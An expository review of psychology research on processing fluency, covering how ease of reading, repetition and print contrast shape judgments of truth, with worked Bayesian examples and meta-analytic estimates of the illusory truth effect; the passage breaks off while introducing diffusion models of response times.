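# Processing fluency as a cue to truth, credibility and quality in human judgment

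## What processing fluency is and how it is manipulated

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, understands or recalls something. Black letters on white paper are easier to read than pale yellow ones, and a familiar name is easier to process than an unfamiliar one. Psychologists call the opposite disfluency. They are interested in fluency because people seem to treat it as evidence on questions it does not settle, such as whether a statement is true or whether its writer is clever.

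According to *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025), memory psychologists began the systematic work on processing fluency. They had long known that people respond faster to items that are repeated, clear or shown for longer. They then noticed that the same variables could create false impressions of familiarity. For example, a sharper display could make people feel that a new word was one they had seen before. The similar effects of such different changes suggested a common cause, a general experience of ease that people notice without knowing where it came from.

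### Speed, felt ease and judgment

Writers on fluency often do not distinguish between how fast a person processes something, how easy the processing feels, and what the person then concludes. Reber, Fazendeiro and Winkielman (2002), in *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences at the Fringe of Consciousness*, use "objective fluency" for speed or accuracy and "subjective fluency" for the feeling. Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, define fluency as a feeling. Winkielman and colleagues also start from the feeling but allow for an "unfelt" kind. For example, a person may recognise a familiar face very fast without any sense of ease, and still respond to the face differently because of that speed. *The Divided Tribes of Fluency* complains that social and cognitive psychologists hold different conceptions of fluency, perhaps without realising it.

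Reber, Wurtz and Zimmermann (2004) found experimental support for this distinction in *Exploring "fringe" consciousness*, where they varied both the font of words and their contrast against the background. Contrast affected whether people detected a briefly shown word, but not whether they could identify it at longer exposures. Font affected identification but not detection. Both changed how easy the words felt, so a researcher who timed only detection would wrongly conclude that font made no difference to ease. Reber and Greifeneder argue more generally that response speed can be an invalid measure of fluency when it misses a stage of processing.

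Response speed can also mislead as a measure of fluency, because people sometimes respond quickly to material that is hard to process. In *Disfluent, But Fast*, Bahník asked people how much they liked made-up words. They liked the pronounceable ones more, as expected, but they decided fastest about the words that were either very easy or very hard to pronounce. The very hard words were so plainly unpronounceable that people could decide about them quickly.

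Researchers also need evidence that the feeling of ease affects judgment. Reber and colleagues noted in 2002 that researchers seldom asked participants how easy something felt, and mostly inferred the feeling from its supposed effects on judgments such as familiarity and truth. This risks circularity. If readers rate clearly printed statements as truer, and the higher rating is the only sign that they felt any ease, nobody has yet tested whether ease caused the higher rating. In *It Felt Fluent and I Liked it*, Forster, Ansorge and Leder made images objectively easier or harder to process and concluded that liking depended on the feeling of ease, not on objective ease. That conclusion fits poorly with the idea of unfelt fluency, and it may not apply to judgments of truth or quality.

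### Where ease comes from

Repetition is the oldest manipulation. The experimenter shows people a list and later shows them the same items mixed with new ones. Reber and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which words emerged slowly from a visual mask and participants pressed a button as soon as they could read them. They identified repeated words sooner. A drawback of exact repetition is that it makes both the look and the meaning of an item familiar. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) avoided this by using paraphrases, which repeated the content of a sentence but changed most of its words and its syntax. Participants first encountered a sentence such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" and later judged "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys."

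Print contrast and typeface affect perceptual fluency, the ease of processing that comes from how something looks or sounds. Experimenters can vary these features without changing the words, as Reber and Schwarz did in 1999 when they showed people statements in colours that contrasted strongly or weakly with the background. Contrast and typeface are surface cues, features of presentation that can affect a judgment without bearing on the content.

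Linguistic fluency is the ease of processing that comes from wording, such as short common words, simple sentences and pronounceable names. Bahník's made-up words are a clean example because they have no meaning that the manipulation could change. In real prose, replacing a long technical term with a short everyday one makes a sentence easier to read but may also make it vaguer, and a reader who then rates it differently may be responding to the vagueness.

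Ease of recall concerns the reader's own thoughts. In the two experiments of *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments (2026)*, participants came up with either two or six reasons for or against the truth of a news headline. Coming up with six reasons is usually harder than coming up with two. The design comes from a 1991 experiment on how assertive people think they are. People who judge by the number of reasons should find the headline more credible after giving six supporting ones, while people who judge by how easily the reasons came to mind should find it more credible after giving two.

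Researchers disagree about whether it matters which of these sources the ease comes from. Schwarz (2004), in *Metacognitive Experiences in Consumer Judgment and Decision Making*, argued that any variable that "increases processing fluency should have the same effect." Vogel and colleagues tested this with 264 online participants and 56 trivia statements. The statements were either new or paraphrases of earlier ones, and both kinds appeared in high and low contrast. Some participants judged whether the statements were true, others how attractive they looked. Repeated content affected judgments of truth more than contrast did, while contrast had the larger effect on judgments of attractiveness. This pattern can't be explained by one manipulation simply being stronger, since the stronger one would have had the larger effect on both judgments. People apparently have some sense of where the ease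 comes from, and use it where it seems relevant. A large effect of repetition on belief is therefore weak grounds for expecting an equally large effect from a nicer typeface.

### The feeling as information

The standard explanation of how ease of processing affects judgment is the feelings-as-information account, which holds that people use their feelings much like any other evidence. When a question is hard, they ask themselves how they feel about the thing they are judging and, as Brashier and Marsh (2020) put it in *Judging Truth*, attribute the feeling to the target.

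Someone who reads an unfamiliar claim in crisp print notices that it is easy to read, but not that the print is the reason. If they are deciding whether the claim is true, they treat this ease as relevant to its truth. If they were instead deciding whether they had seen the claim before, they would treat the same ease as a sign of familiarity.

A naive theory, an everyday belief about what makes thinking easy or hard, links the feeling to an answer. Schwarz claims that what people conclude from a given experience of ease depends on which theory they apply. These theories can lead to opposite conclusions. In an example from Winkielman and colleagues, a reader who finds a text easy may decide that the author is either a skilled writer or a simpleton. The account therefore predicts that ease will raise a rating only when the reader's theory links ease to the quality being rated.

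The account also predicts that people will stop using ease as evidence once they think it came from an irrelevant source, an effect researchers call discounting. Reber and colleagues report a test by Winkielman and Fazendeiro, who showed people pictures straight after related or unrelated words (a lock after "key", a desk after "snow"). People liked the pictures more after related words, but this difference disappeared among those told that the background music might be affecting their reactions. Since the pictures and words were the same, this suggests that participants had been treating the feeling of ease as a reaction to the picture.

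### Other ways that presentation can raise a rating

Suppose one editor reads a manuscript in clear type, another reads the same words in faint grey print, and the first gives the higher score. The two versions are a content-matched pair, meaning that they say the same thing and differ only in presentation. Fluency may explain the higher score, if the first editor took ease of reading as a sign of good work, but there are at least three other explanations.

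The editor with the clean copy may have given the manuscript a higher score simply because they understood more of it. A reader who can't make out a clause in bad print may miss a step of the argument. The higher score would then reflect the manuscript's content, not an illusion. Giving both editors a short comprehension test would help show whether this explains the difference.

Or the page may have looked attractive, and the good impression spread to qualities unrelated to looks, which psychologists call a halo effect. Positive feeling does seem to affect belief independently of ease. Brashier and Marsh describe an experiment by Unkelbach and colleagues, who gave people favourable and unfavourable versions of the same statistic, for example that the divorce rate in Grenada is lower, or higher, than in the rest of Spain. Repetition made both versions seem truer, so it did not work through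 pleasantness alone, but claims that gave people a more positive feeling also seemed truer apart from any effect of repetition. In practice, the effects of ease and positive feeling are hard to separate because easy processing is itself mildly pleasant. People report this pleasure, and the muscles they use to smile become slightly more active.

Finally, the editor may have inferred that an author who took this much trouble over the layout probably took trouble over the facts. This inference is based on visible care and doesn't depend on the text feeling easy to read, unlike the case of the skilled writer and the simpleton, where the reader starts from how easy the text felt. A dense page of small, carefully set type could separate the two explanations, because it should be rated poorly if ease drives ratings and well if signs of care do.

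When presentation changes a judgment, fluency is not necessarily the cause. Researchers have long disagreed about the effect of font size, for example. In 2008 Rhodes and Castel asked people to study words in 48-point or 18-point type and to predict how well they would remember each one. People predicted better memory for the large words but remembered both sizes about equally well. Many researchers cited this as an effect of perceptual fluency. Then Mueller and colleagues (2014) found that people processed the two sizes equally fast. Most people believed that large words are easier to remember, and they made the same predictions when told only that a large or small word was about to appear, so the belief alone was enough to produce the effect.

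Undorf, Zimdahl and Bernstein (2017), in *Perceptual fluency contributes to effects of stimulus size on judgments of learning*, replied that 18-point type is easy to read at normal distances, so the earlier experiments had never varied ease of reading. They used pictures that started too small to recognise and grew step by step, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. The sooner people recognised a picture, the better they expected to remember it. In a later experiment with words, this link appeared among people who did the task themselves but not among observers, who could rely only on their beliefs.

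Chang and Brainerd (2022), in *Association and dissociation between judgments of learning and memory*, pooled 93 experiments on font size and predicted memory and found a small-to-moderate effect. Their working explanation is that fluency does not cause the effect, but they also cite experiments in which people identified larger words faster and that speed statistically accounted for part of it. Much of the disagreement about fluency's role is over which measure of speed to trust, the same problem that arose with contrast and font.

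### Some statistics

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two group means in units of their standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. In the first experiment by Undorf and colleagues, people estimated their chance of later recognising a picture at 63.70% on average after fast trials and 61.45% after slow ones. The standard deviation was about 14 points, which makes d about 0.16. The published figure is 0.49. Both are correct, because the published figure divides the same 2.25 points by the standard deviation of the fast-minus-slow differences across people, which is much smaller. Comparing values of d from experiments with different designs therefore requires some care.

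A 95% confidence interval is a range that researchers calculate by a method which, over many repetitions of a study, would capture the true value 95% of the time. Undorf and colleagues estimated that fast trials raised predictions by 5.80 points by way of quicker recognition, with an interval from 4.52 to 7.07. Zero lies well outside it. (The net gain was only 2.25 points because, at equal recognition times, fast trials lowered predictions.)

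Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a change of layout raises an essay's wins from 50 to 60 out of 100 comparisons, its odds of winning rise from 1 (50/50) to 1.5 (60/40). The odds ratio is the new odds divided by the old, which here is also 1.5.

In a preregistered replication, researchers repeat an earlier experiment after putting their hypothesis, sample size and analysis on record. This stops them from choosing the best-looking result afterwards. If they test twenty independent outcomes and there is no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is about 64%. If they commit to a single outcome in advance, the chance stays at 5%.

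Corrections for small-study effects address a related problem in meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many studies. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference must reach a d of about 0.64 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.20 when each group has 200. If journals mostly publish significant results, the small studies they publish will exaggerate the effect. One common correction plots each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and extends the trend to a standard error of zero. If studies with a standard error of 0.3 average a d of 0.5, and those with 0.1 average 0.2, the corrected estimate is 0.05. That estimate can be too low, because small studies sometimes produce effects that really are larger by using stronger manipulations.

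## How a feeling of ease becomes a judgment

The feelings-as-information account explains how ease can affect a judgment of truth, but not why it should make a statement seem more true rather than less. A reader could just as well take ease as a sign that the statement is only a slogan. Yet people with no other guidance tend to judge easily processed statements true, and psychologists disagree about why.

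### Ease is pleasant and truth is good

One explanation is that easy processing feels mildly pleasant, and truth has pleasant associations too. *The Role of Valence Matching in the Truth-by-Repetition Effect* (Béna, Mierop and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which people rated words on a nine-point scale from unhappy to happy. "True" averaged 7.51 and "false" 3.27. Someone who feels slightly good while reading a statement might therefore answer "true" because that word also feels good, without having any belief about what ease means.

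Béna and colleagues tested whether repeated statements seem true mainly because repetition makes them feel pleasant. Participants read 30 trivia statements and a week later judged 60, half of them new, by clicking on pictures. For one group, a pleasant picture, such as a butterfly, meant "true" and an unpleasant one, such as a snake, meant "false". The other group had the opposite pairing. If pleasure explained most of the effect of repetition, the effect should have mostly disappeared in the second group. It was only slightly smaller there, and a Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether even that difference was real. Two very similar earlier experiments by the same team had found no significant difference.

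The pleasure account also does not easily explain why repetition makes people more likely to apply an unflattering label. Béna, Corneille and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Tests Replicate Corneille et al.'s (2020) Fake News by Repetition Effect*, asked 160 people whether statements had "been previously used as a Fake News" on social media. Participants said yes to 53% of the statements they had read earlier in the session and 43% of the new ones. The study repeated an experiment, reported in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, that had been run with software containing errors. Since "fake news" is an unpleasant label, a pleasant feeling should have made people less willing to apply it.

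When the researchers asked other participants whether statements were false, repetition did not produce more "yes" answers, which suggests that ease does not simply make people say yes to whatever they are asked. The wording of the fake news question raises a stronger objection. Participants had to judge whether a statement had been used before, and they may have said yes only because it was familiar. The result still counts against the pleasure account, but it is weaker evidence that people read ease as a sign of falsehood when they think about social media.

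### Ease as a learned sign of truth

According to the ecological account, people have learned from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true. *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect* (Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, 2011) compares this ease to converging lines on a sheet of paper, which give an impression of depth even to someone who knows the paper is flat. The impression is automatic, but people can decide how to interpret it. *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (Unkelbach and Stahl, 2009) uses a statistical model of people's answers and similarly concludes that repetition automatically increases ease, but that people's interpretation of that ease can change.

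If people learned the link between ease and truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach (2007) tested this in *Reversing the Truth Effect* by first training participants on statements whose truth they already knew, such as "A day has 24 h." and "Aluminum is heavier than gold." For some participants, all the true statements appeared in easy-to-read, high-contrast print and all the false ones in low contrast. For others, this was reversed. Everyone then judged the truth of obscure claims printed in high or low contrast, including one about whether cactuses can reproduce without fertilisation.

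People judged the high-contrast claims true more often after the ordinary training, and the low-contrast claims true more often after the reversed training. This is hard to reconcile with a simple pleasure account, because high-contrast print presumably felt just as pleasant after people had learned to treat it as a sign of falsehood. Learning would still determine the direction of the effect even if, as a defender of the account could argue, people had learned to distrust the pleasure.

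The ecological account predicted the reversal, but participants may instead have learned a rule about colour, such as "the dark ones are false", without using ease at all. Unkelbach's third experiment addressed this by training people with contrast and testing them with repetition. The reversal carried over, making people less inclined to believe repeated statements, which a rule about dark print cannot explain. The case against the colour rule therefore depends largely on this transfer, but a later experiment, in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, did not find it when contrast and repetition were varied together.

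Reversing the link between ease and truth in the laboratory doesn't show that people learned the usual link from life, either. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) consider a related worry, that a cue can't be dependable if people can reinterpret it so quickly. They reply that people learn what ease means in a particular context. Experienced readers of murder mysteries, for example, know that the obvious suspect is innocent, but they don't apply that rule to the newspaper. This is plausible, but Unkelbach's participants knew the right answers during training. In ordinary life nobody marks the answers, so people can most easily learn that ease goes with the statements they already believe.

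The effect also reverses when people are told that the statements they saw earlier were false. In an experiment by Unkelbach and colleagues, participants who were told nothing about the earlier statements judged obscure true statements to be true 75% of the time if they had seen them before and 38% if they had not. Among participants who were told that all the earlier statements were false, the figures were 15% and 55%. But these participants could have recognised the old statements and applied what they had been told, so the result is weaker evidence about ease than Unkelbach's training experiments.

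### Links in memory

In *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, Unkelbach and Rom (2017) offer an explanation that does not require a feeling of ease. They propose that people judge a statement by what its terms refer to in memory and by how well those references fit together. Someone who reads that fibrinogen is made in the liver may never have connected the two before. Reading the sentence links them in memory, and when the person reads it again, this small network is consistent with it.

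This theory predicts that new statements will seem truer if they share references with statements people have already read, and Unkelbach and Rom found that they do. They also found that the number and coherence of the references affected judged truth, and they devised conditions in which the theory predicts that repetition will make no difference. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, extend the work to conclusions that a reader could draw from earlier statements. For example, someone might read that A is larger than B and B is larger than C, and then read the claim that A is larger than C.

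Coherent memories may also make a statement easier to process, and people could notice the coherence through that ease. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which people processed groups of three related words more easily than unrelated ones, even when they were unaware of the relation. The referential and ecological accounts could therefore both be right about repetition, but they differ over print contrast. The referential theory cannot explain the effect of contrast, or its reversal after training, because a darker typeface adds nothing to a reader's memory of fibrinogen. The theory does fit the finding by Vogel and colleagues that repeated content affected judgments of truth more than contrast did.

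### When ease is evidence

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people who have learned to treat ease as a sign of truth are justified in doing so. They take their standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a mental process that produces true beliefs reliably enough. For Reber and Unkelbach, reliably enough means better than chance, so more than half of the resulting judgments must be right.

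Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a statement is true, given that it feels easy:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

P(true) is the prior, the probability that the statement is true before the reader takes ease into account. P(easy | true) is the share of true statements that feel easy, and P(easy | false) is the share of false ones that do.

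Suppose a statement has a prior probability of 0.5 of being true, and 60% of true statements but only 40% of false ones feel easy. Out of 100 statements, 30 of the 50 true ones and 20 of the 50 false ones feel easy. So 30 of the 50 easy statements are true, and a feeling of ease raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.5 to 0.6. If ease were equally common among true and false statements, the probability would stay at 0.5.

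Reber and Unkelbach restrict their argument to statements that a person has met before. They assume that an encounter with a statement makes it easier to process whether or not it is true. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) are then equal and cancel out of the formula, which leaves

P(true | easy) = P(true)

The argument for trusting ease assumes that most of the statements a person has encountered are true, so an easy statement is more likely to be true than false. This is an odd defence of ease, because under these conditions ease does nothing to separate true statements from false ones. At most, it indicates that the person has encountered the statement before.

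A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper instead counted all possible statements, including the countless false ones that nobody has ever uttered. The reviewer supposed that one statement in 1,000 is true, and that a third of true statements are easy to process, compared with one in 1,000 false ones. Ease is then powerful evidence, since it raises the probability that a statement is true from 0.001 to about 0.25, but a person who believed every easy statement would usually be wrong. Reber and Unkelbach reply that they are asking whether an individual may believe the statements he or she has actually encountered. That is reasonable, but their argument therefore gives no grounds for doubting a new statement, as they acknowledge.

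Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons for thinking that most statements people encounter are true. Speakers usually say what they believe. A comparison of cancer information on Wikipedia and in a professionally maintained database found inaccuracies in under 2% of each. And the Cheops pyramid has only one correct present height but any number of wrong ones, so people should come across the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. The pyramid argument is the most useful because it gives a reason to expect true statements to feel easier to process than false ones, which would make ease evidence of truth. Reber and Unkelbach make exceptions for advertising and political campaigns, where people repeat falsehoods on purpose. They also admit that nobody has directly measured how many of the statements people encounter are true, and encyclopedias are more accurate than most sources.

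Doing better than chance is also a weak standard. Reber and Unkelbach cite an earlier experiment in which people judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of those statements were true, people would be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Someone who believed every repeated statement would be right 90% of the time.

### Repetition from a credible source

In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) give a stronger defence of using repetition as a cue to truth. They model a source that chooses statements from a pool of true and false ones. The source's credibility, α, is how many times as likely it is to choose a particular true statement as a particular false one. Each time a listener hears the same statement, the odds that it is true are therefore multiplied by roughly α.

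If α is 2 and the listener starts at even odds, the probability that the statement is true rises to 0.67 after one hearing, 0.80 after two and 0.89 after three. These shrinking increases match the finding that each additional repetition adds less to belief. If α is 1/2, the probability falls to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.11, and a sensible listener should believe the statement less each time. Repetition helps with a credible source only because such a source sometimes makes mistakes; if it never did, one hearing would be enough.

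Orchinik and colleagues tested the model on 4,966 people, who first saw 16 news headlines, of which either 12 or 4 were true, depending on the condition. Participants then rated how much they believed 18 headlines, some of which they had already seen. Repetition raised belief much less in the mostly false condition. According to the abstract of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, which gives the sample as 4,947, most people in that condition showed no repetition effect. In a second experiment, 2,484 people rated statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Trust in the speaker predicted the effect of repetition better than the statement's plausibility or familiarity did.

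In both conditions of the headline experiment, half of the repeated headlines were true. Among the new headlines that people rated, three quarters were true in the mostly true condition and one quarter in the mostly false one. People gave repetition more credit in the mostly true condition, where repeated headlines were less likely to be true than new ones, and less credit in the mostly false condition, where they were more likely to be true. Participants seem to have responded to the general quality of the headlines, as the model predicts, and not to any link between repetition and truth. This supports the view that the habit is adapted to ordinary life, but also shows how it can mislead people in a particular setting.

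The model also counts every repetition as a new choice by the source. But a politician who chooses a slogan and repeats it fifty times has made only one choice, so the later repetitions add no evidence. Listeners may also have trouble judging a source's credibility separately from repetition. The four experiments in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) suggest that repetition itself makes a source seem more credible. If so, a persistent liar could weaken the credibility check that is supposed to protect the listener.

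### Print and layout

Reber and Unkelbach develop their argument for the case of repetition, but they suggest that a similar analysis would apply to other sources of ease. The argument does not apply well to print quality. Suppose that 90% of the statements in a newspaper are true and that the printer's ink runs low at random. Crisp and faint statements then both have a 0.9 probability of being true. The high prior justifies believing both, but it gives the reader no reason to believe the crisp ones more, as people do in experiments on contrast. The model of Orchinik and colleagues does not justify this difference in belief either, because clearer print does not change how many times a source has chosen to make a claim.

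Layout can be evidence of accuracy when the two are related. A publisher that pays for a designer may also pay for a fact-checker. If half of all reports are accurate, and 80% of accurate reports and 40% of inaccurate ones have a good layout, then a report with a good layout has a 0.67 probability of being accurate. But an author can improve the layout without checking any facts. Once a free template gives almost every report a good layout, the two percentages converge and the probability goes back to 0.5. If authors with weak evidence put more effort into presentation, so that 80% of inaccurate reports and only 60% of accurate ones have a good layout, then a good layout becomes evidence against accuracy and the probability drops to 0.43.

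The best defence of treating legible print as a cue to truth is that people often can't tell exactly why a statement feels easy to read, and most differences in ease may come from familiarity and coherence, which have some connection with truth. A general habit of trusting ease could then be worth having even though print sometimes misleads people. How often it misleads them depends on how much print varies and on who controls it. It will seldom mislead people whose books all use similar type, but may often mislead those surrounded by advertisers who have studied legibility.

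Expectations probably limit how much ease misleads people. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which ease increased a statement's perceived truth most when it was unexpected, following a series of statements that were harder to process. If every page is crisply printed, crisp printing may add little credibility, though a badly printed page may lose some.

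## Repeated statements and judged truth

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a statement as truer after encountering it before. Psychologists have studied it for almost fifty years, and it supplies most of the evidence that people treat ease of processing as a sign of truth. However, repetition does more than make a statement easier to process, so measuring the size of the effect doesn't establish its cause.

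### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave people 60 plausible but obscure statements and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later study of repeated opinions, quotes a true one, that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too, and a false one, that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared in all three. Ratings of these repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

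Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, people read or hear a list of statements, often while doing another task, such as rating how interesting each one is. After a delay of minutes to months, they judge the truth of a second list, usually half old and half new.

In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) distinguished two ways of measuring the effect. A within-items comparison measures how much a statement's truth rating rises from the first encounter to the second. A between-items comparison compares the ratings of repeated and new statements in the same test. Only the within-items comparison requires people to judge a statement's truth when they first see it, and that early judgment affects the results.

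### How large the effect is

Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found an effect of d = 0.39 within items and 0.50 between items. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, tried to update this analysis but gave up because calculating d requires standard deviations, which 23 of the 51 studies had not reported. Dechêne and colleagues had substituted standard deviations from the other studies. If the studies that reported them were also more precise, the substituted values were too small and the resulting effects too large.

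Henderson and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Of 129 studies that reported an overall test of the effect, 124 (96%) found it. Even if the effect were real in every study, that success rate would require an average power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of about 96%, but estimates for psychology as a whole are below 50%.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, went ahead with a new meta-analysis of 182 studies, with 366 effect sizes from 31,184 participants. They report Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small adjustment for sample size. According to their *Supplementary Information*, the average was 0.57 before they corrected for small-study effects. After the correction it was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Because of the same gaps in reporting, they had to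 estimate standard deviations for 136 of the effects. The corrected average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44, depending on how they made these estimates.

Ye and colleagues left out within-items comparisons, so their corrected estimate of 0.37 should be compared with 0.50, and is about a quarter lower. Its closeness to the older figure of 0.39 is a coincidence. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 puts the average rating of repeated statements at about the 64th percentile of ratings of new ones.

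An average also hides a great deal here. From the variation that Ye and colleagues report, the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, larger than the average itself. On a bell curve, about a fifth of them would be zero or negative. Some of this spread may be an artefact of dividing by standard deviations that differ between studies, and their correction for small studies is less accurate when effects vary this much. But much of it comes from what experimenters asked people to read and do in the exposure phase:

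| Exposure phase | Corrected g | 95% interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 | 12 |
| Task: judge whether each statement is true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Task: something unrelated to truth | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
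| Task: only read or listen | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Cue that the statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| No cue | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement is true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |

People who judge a statement's truth when they first encounter it later show almost no effect of repetition. They may have recalled what they knew about the subject, or they may stick to their first answer. This may also help explain why Dechêne and colleagues found a smaller effect within items, where every comparison starts with a truth judgment.

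The negative effect for false cues is weaker evidence about ease than it seems, because someone who remembers that a statement was marked false has a good reason to reject it, however easy it feels. The effect may also depend on the kind of cue. It was −0.90 when researchers told people after the exposure phase which statements were false, and 0.27 when statements simply carried a "false" label, but these figures rest on only seven and five effects.

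Ye and colleagues also found larger effects when people saw each statement for more than five seconds, though this result depended partly on how the researchers filled in missing data. Together, the features they examined explained about 37% of the variation between studies.

The share of true statements in the materials made no detectable difference to the effect of repetition. This seems to conflict with the headline experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, in which repetition raised belief much less when most of the headlines were false. The two results are compatible if people adjust only when they can tell that they are reading many false statements, which is often possible with headlines but harder with obscure trivia.

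### How narrow the evidence is

Henderson and colleagues produced a systematic map, a catalogue of what researchers have studied and how, rather than a meta-analysis. It covers 181 studies found through searches in February 2020. Three quarters of the studies used trivia statements, and more than half tested students. The published studies' first authors each worked in one of 12 Western countries, and nearly half worked in the United States.

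Most studies tested people in the same session as the exposure phase, and only about 6% of tests came more than a month later. In 85% of studies, people encountered each statement once before the test. Statements were repeated word for word in 82% of studies and paraphrased in 4%. Only 8% checked whether participants already knew if the statements were true.

The typical participant, then, is a student who reads an obscure fact and finds it somewhat more believable when they see the same sentence again within the hour. This is very different from hearing a political claim for months, in different words and from different people. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week, but they could not reliably show that the effect fades, because studies with different delays also differed in other ways. Their larger collection includes more headlines and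 paraphrases but is no more geographically diverse, with one article from Asia and one from South America.

People also have the least other information to go on when they judge trivia. The smaller effect for headlines suggests that trivia studies may overstate how much repetition affects belief in claims people can assess for themselves. However, *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* shows that the effect persists even for claims people have reasons to reject.

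### Whether knowledge comes first

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the fact it contradicts. Researchers had long assumed that repetition affects only statements whose truth people don't know. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) included statements that contradicted well-known facts, then checked what each participant knew, and found that repetition made these statements seem truer too. In one example from the study, described in Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to believe it, even if they could name the kilt when asked.

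In a second experiment, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people reach an answer. In the knowledge-first model, a person finds relevant knowledge with probability K and answers correctly. Otherwise, the person relies on ease with probability F and answers "true". If neither happens, the person guesses "true" with probability G. The ease-first model reverses the first two steps, so people consult their knowledge only when they do not rely on ease. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

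Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.2 to 0.3. For a falsehood nobody knows anything about (K = 0), both models predict that "true" answers will rise by 5 percentage points. For a well-known falsehood (K = 0.9), the knowledge-first model predicts a rise of half a point, from 6% to 6.5%, and the ease-first model predicts a rise of 9.5 points, from 24% to 33.5%. The two formulas are algebraically equivalent for true statements, because knowledge and ease both lead to the answer "true", so researchers can distinguish the models only by testing falsehoods that people know to be false.

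Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair. The original knowledge-first model could not separate ease from guessing, and it assumed that people recall relevant knowledge as readily for false statements as for true ones. The statement that a glider has no engine matches what a person has stored, but to reject the statement that a helicopter has no engine, the person must find the right fact and notice the conflict. After they allowed for this, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets. They also point out that the norms used in 2015 counted a falsehood as "known" even if only 60% of people had answered correctly.

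They then ran two experiments with 324 participants in total. In the first, 198 people rated 60 statements for interest and later judged the truth of 120, a third of them wildly implausible. Repetition raised belief in true statements (d = 0.37) more than in plausible falsehoods (0.25) or implausible ones (0.17). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the ease-first model did not, even in a version that let repetition add less ease to implausible statements.

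The second experiment gives their conclusion less support. Before each judgment, 126 students saw either a helpful fact (for example, that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't) or an irrelevant one. The helpful facts made the students much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, but neither fitted adequately by the usual statistical test. Repetition affected true statements much more than false ones, while both models predict the opposite.

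The smaller effect on implausible falsehoods has another possible explanation. Aktepe and Heck (2024), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the illusory truth effect*, propose that repetition adds a constant amount to an underlying sense of truth, which produces fewer extra "true" answers when almost everyone says "false". The same addition that raises the share of "true" answers from 50% to 60% would raise it only from 5% to about 8%. Their reanalysis of two earlier studies gave mixed results, but because this explanation is possible, a small effect on statements that few people call true does not by itself show that knowledge stopped people from relying on ease of processing.

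People probably rely on knowledge over fluency when a falsehood is blatant, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment. In that experiment, repetition still made implausible statements seem slightly truer. On the knowledge-first account, this happens because people sometimes fail to retrieve what they know.

### Reading speed, bias and evidence

These models use only people's answers, so "first" describes which process wins, not which happens earlier. Response times can reveal more about the steps. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analysed response times with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for "true" or "false". The model estimates three things that repetition might change. The drift rate is the speed and direction of this build-up.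 The starting point is a bias, since someone who begins nearer to "true" needs less evidence to answer "true". Nondecision time covers everything else, such as reading the statement and pressing the key.

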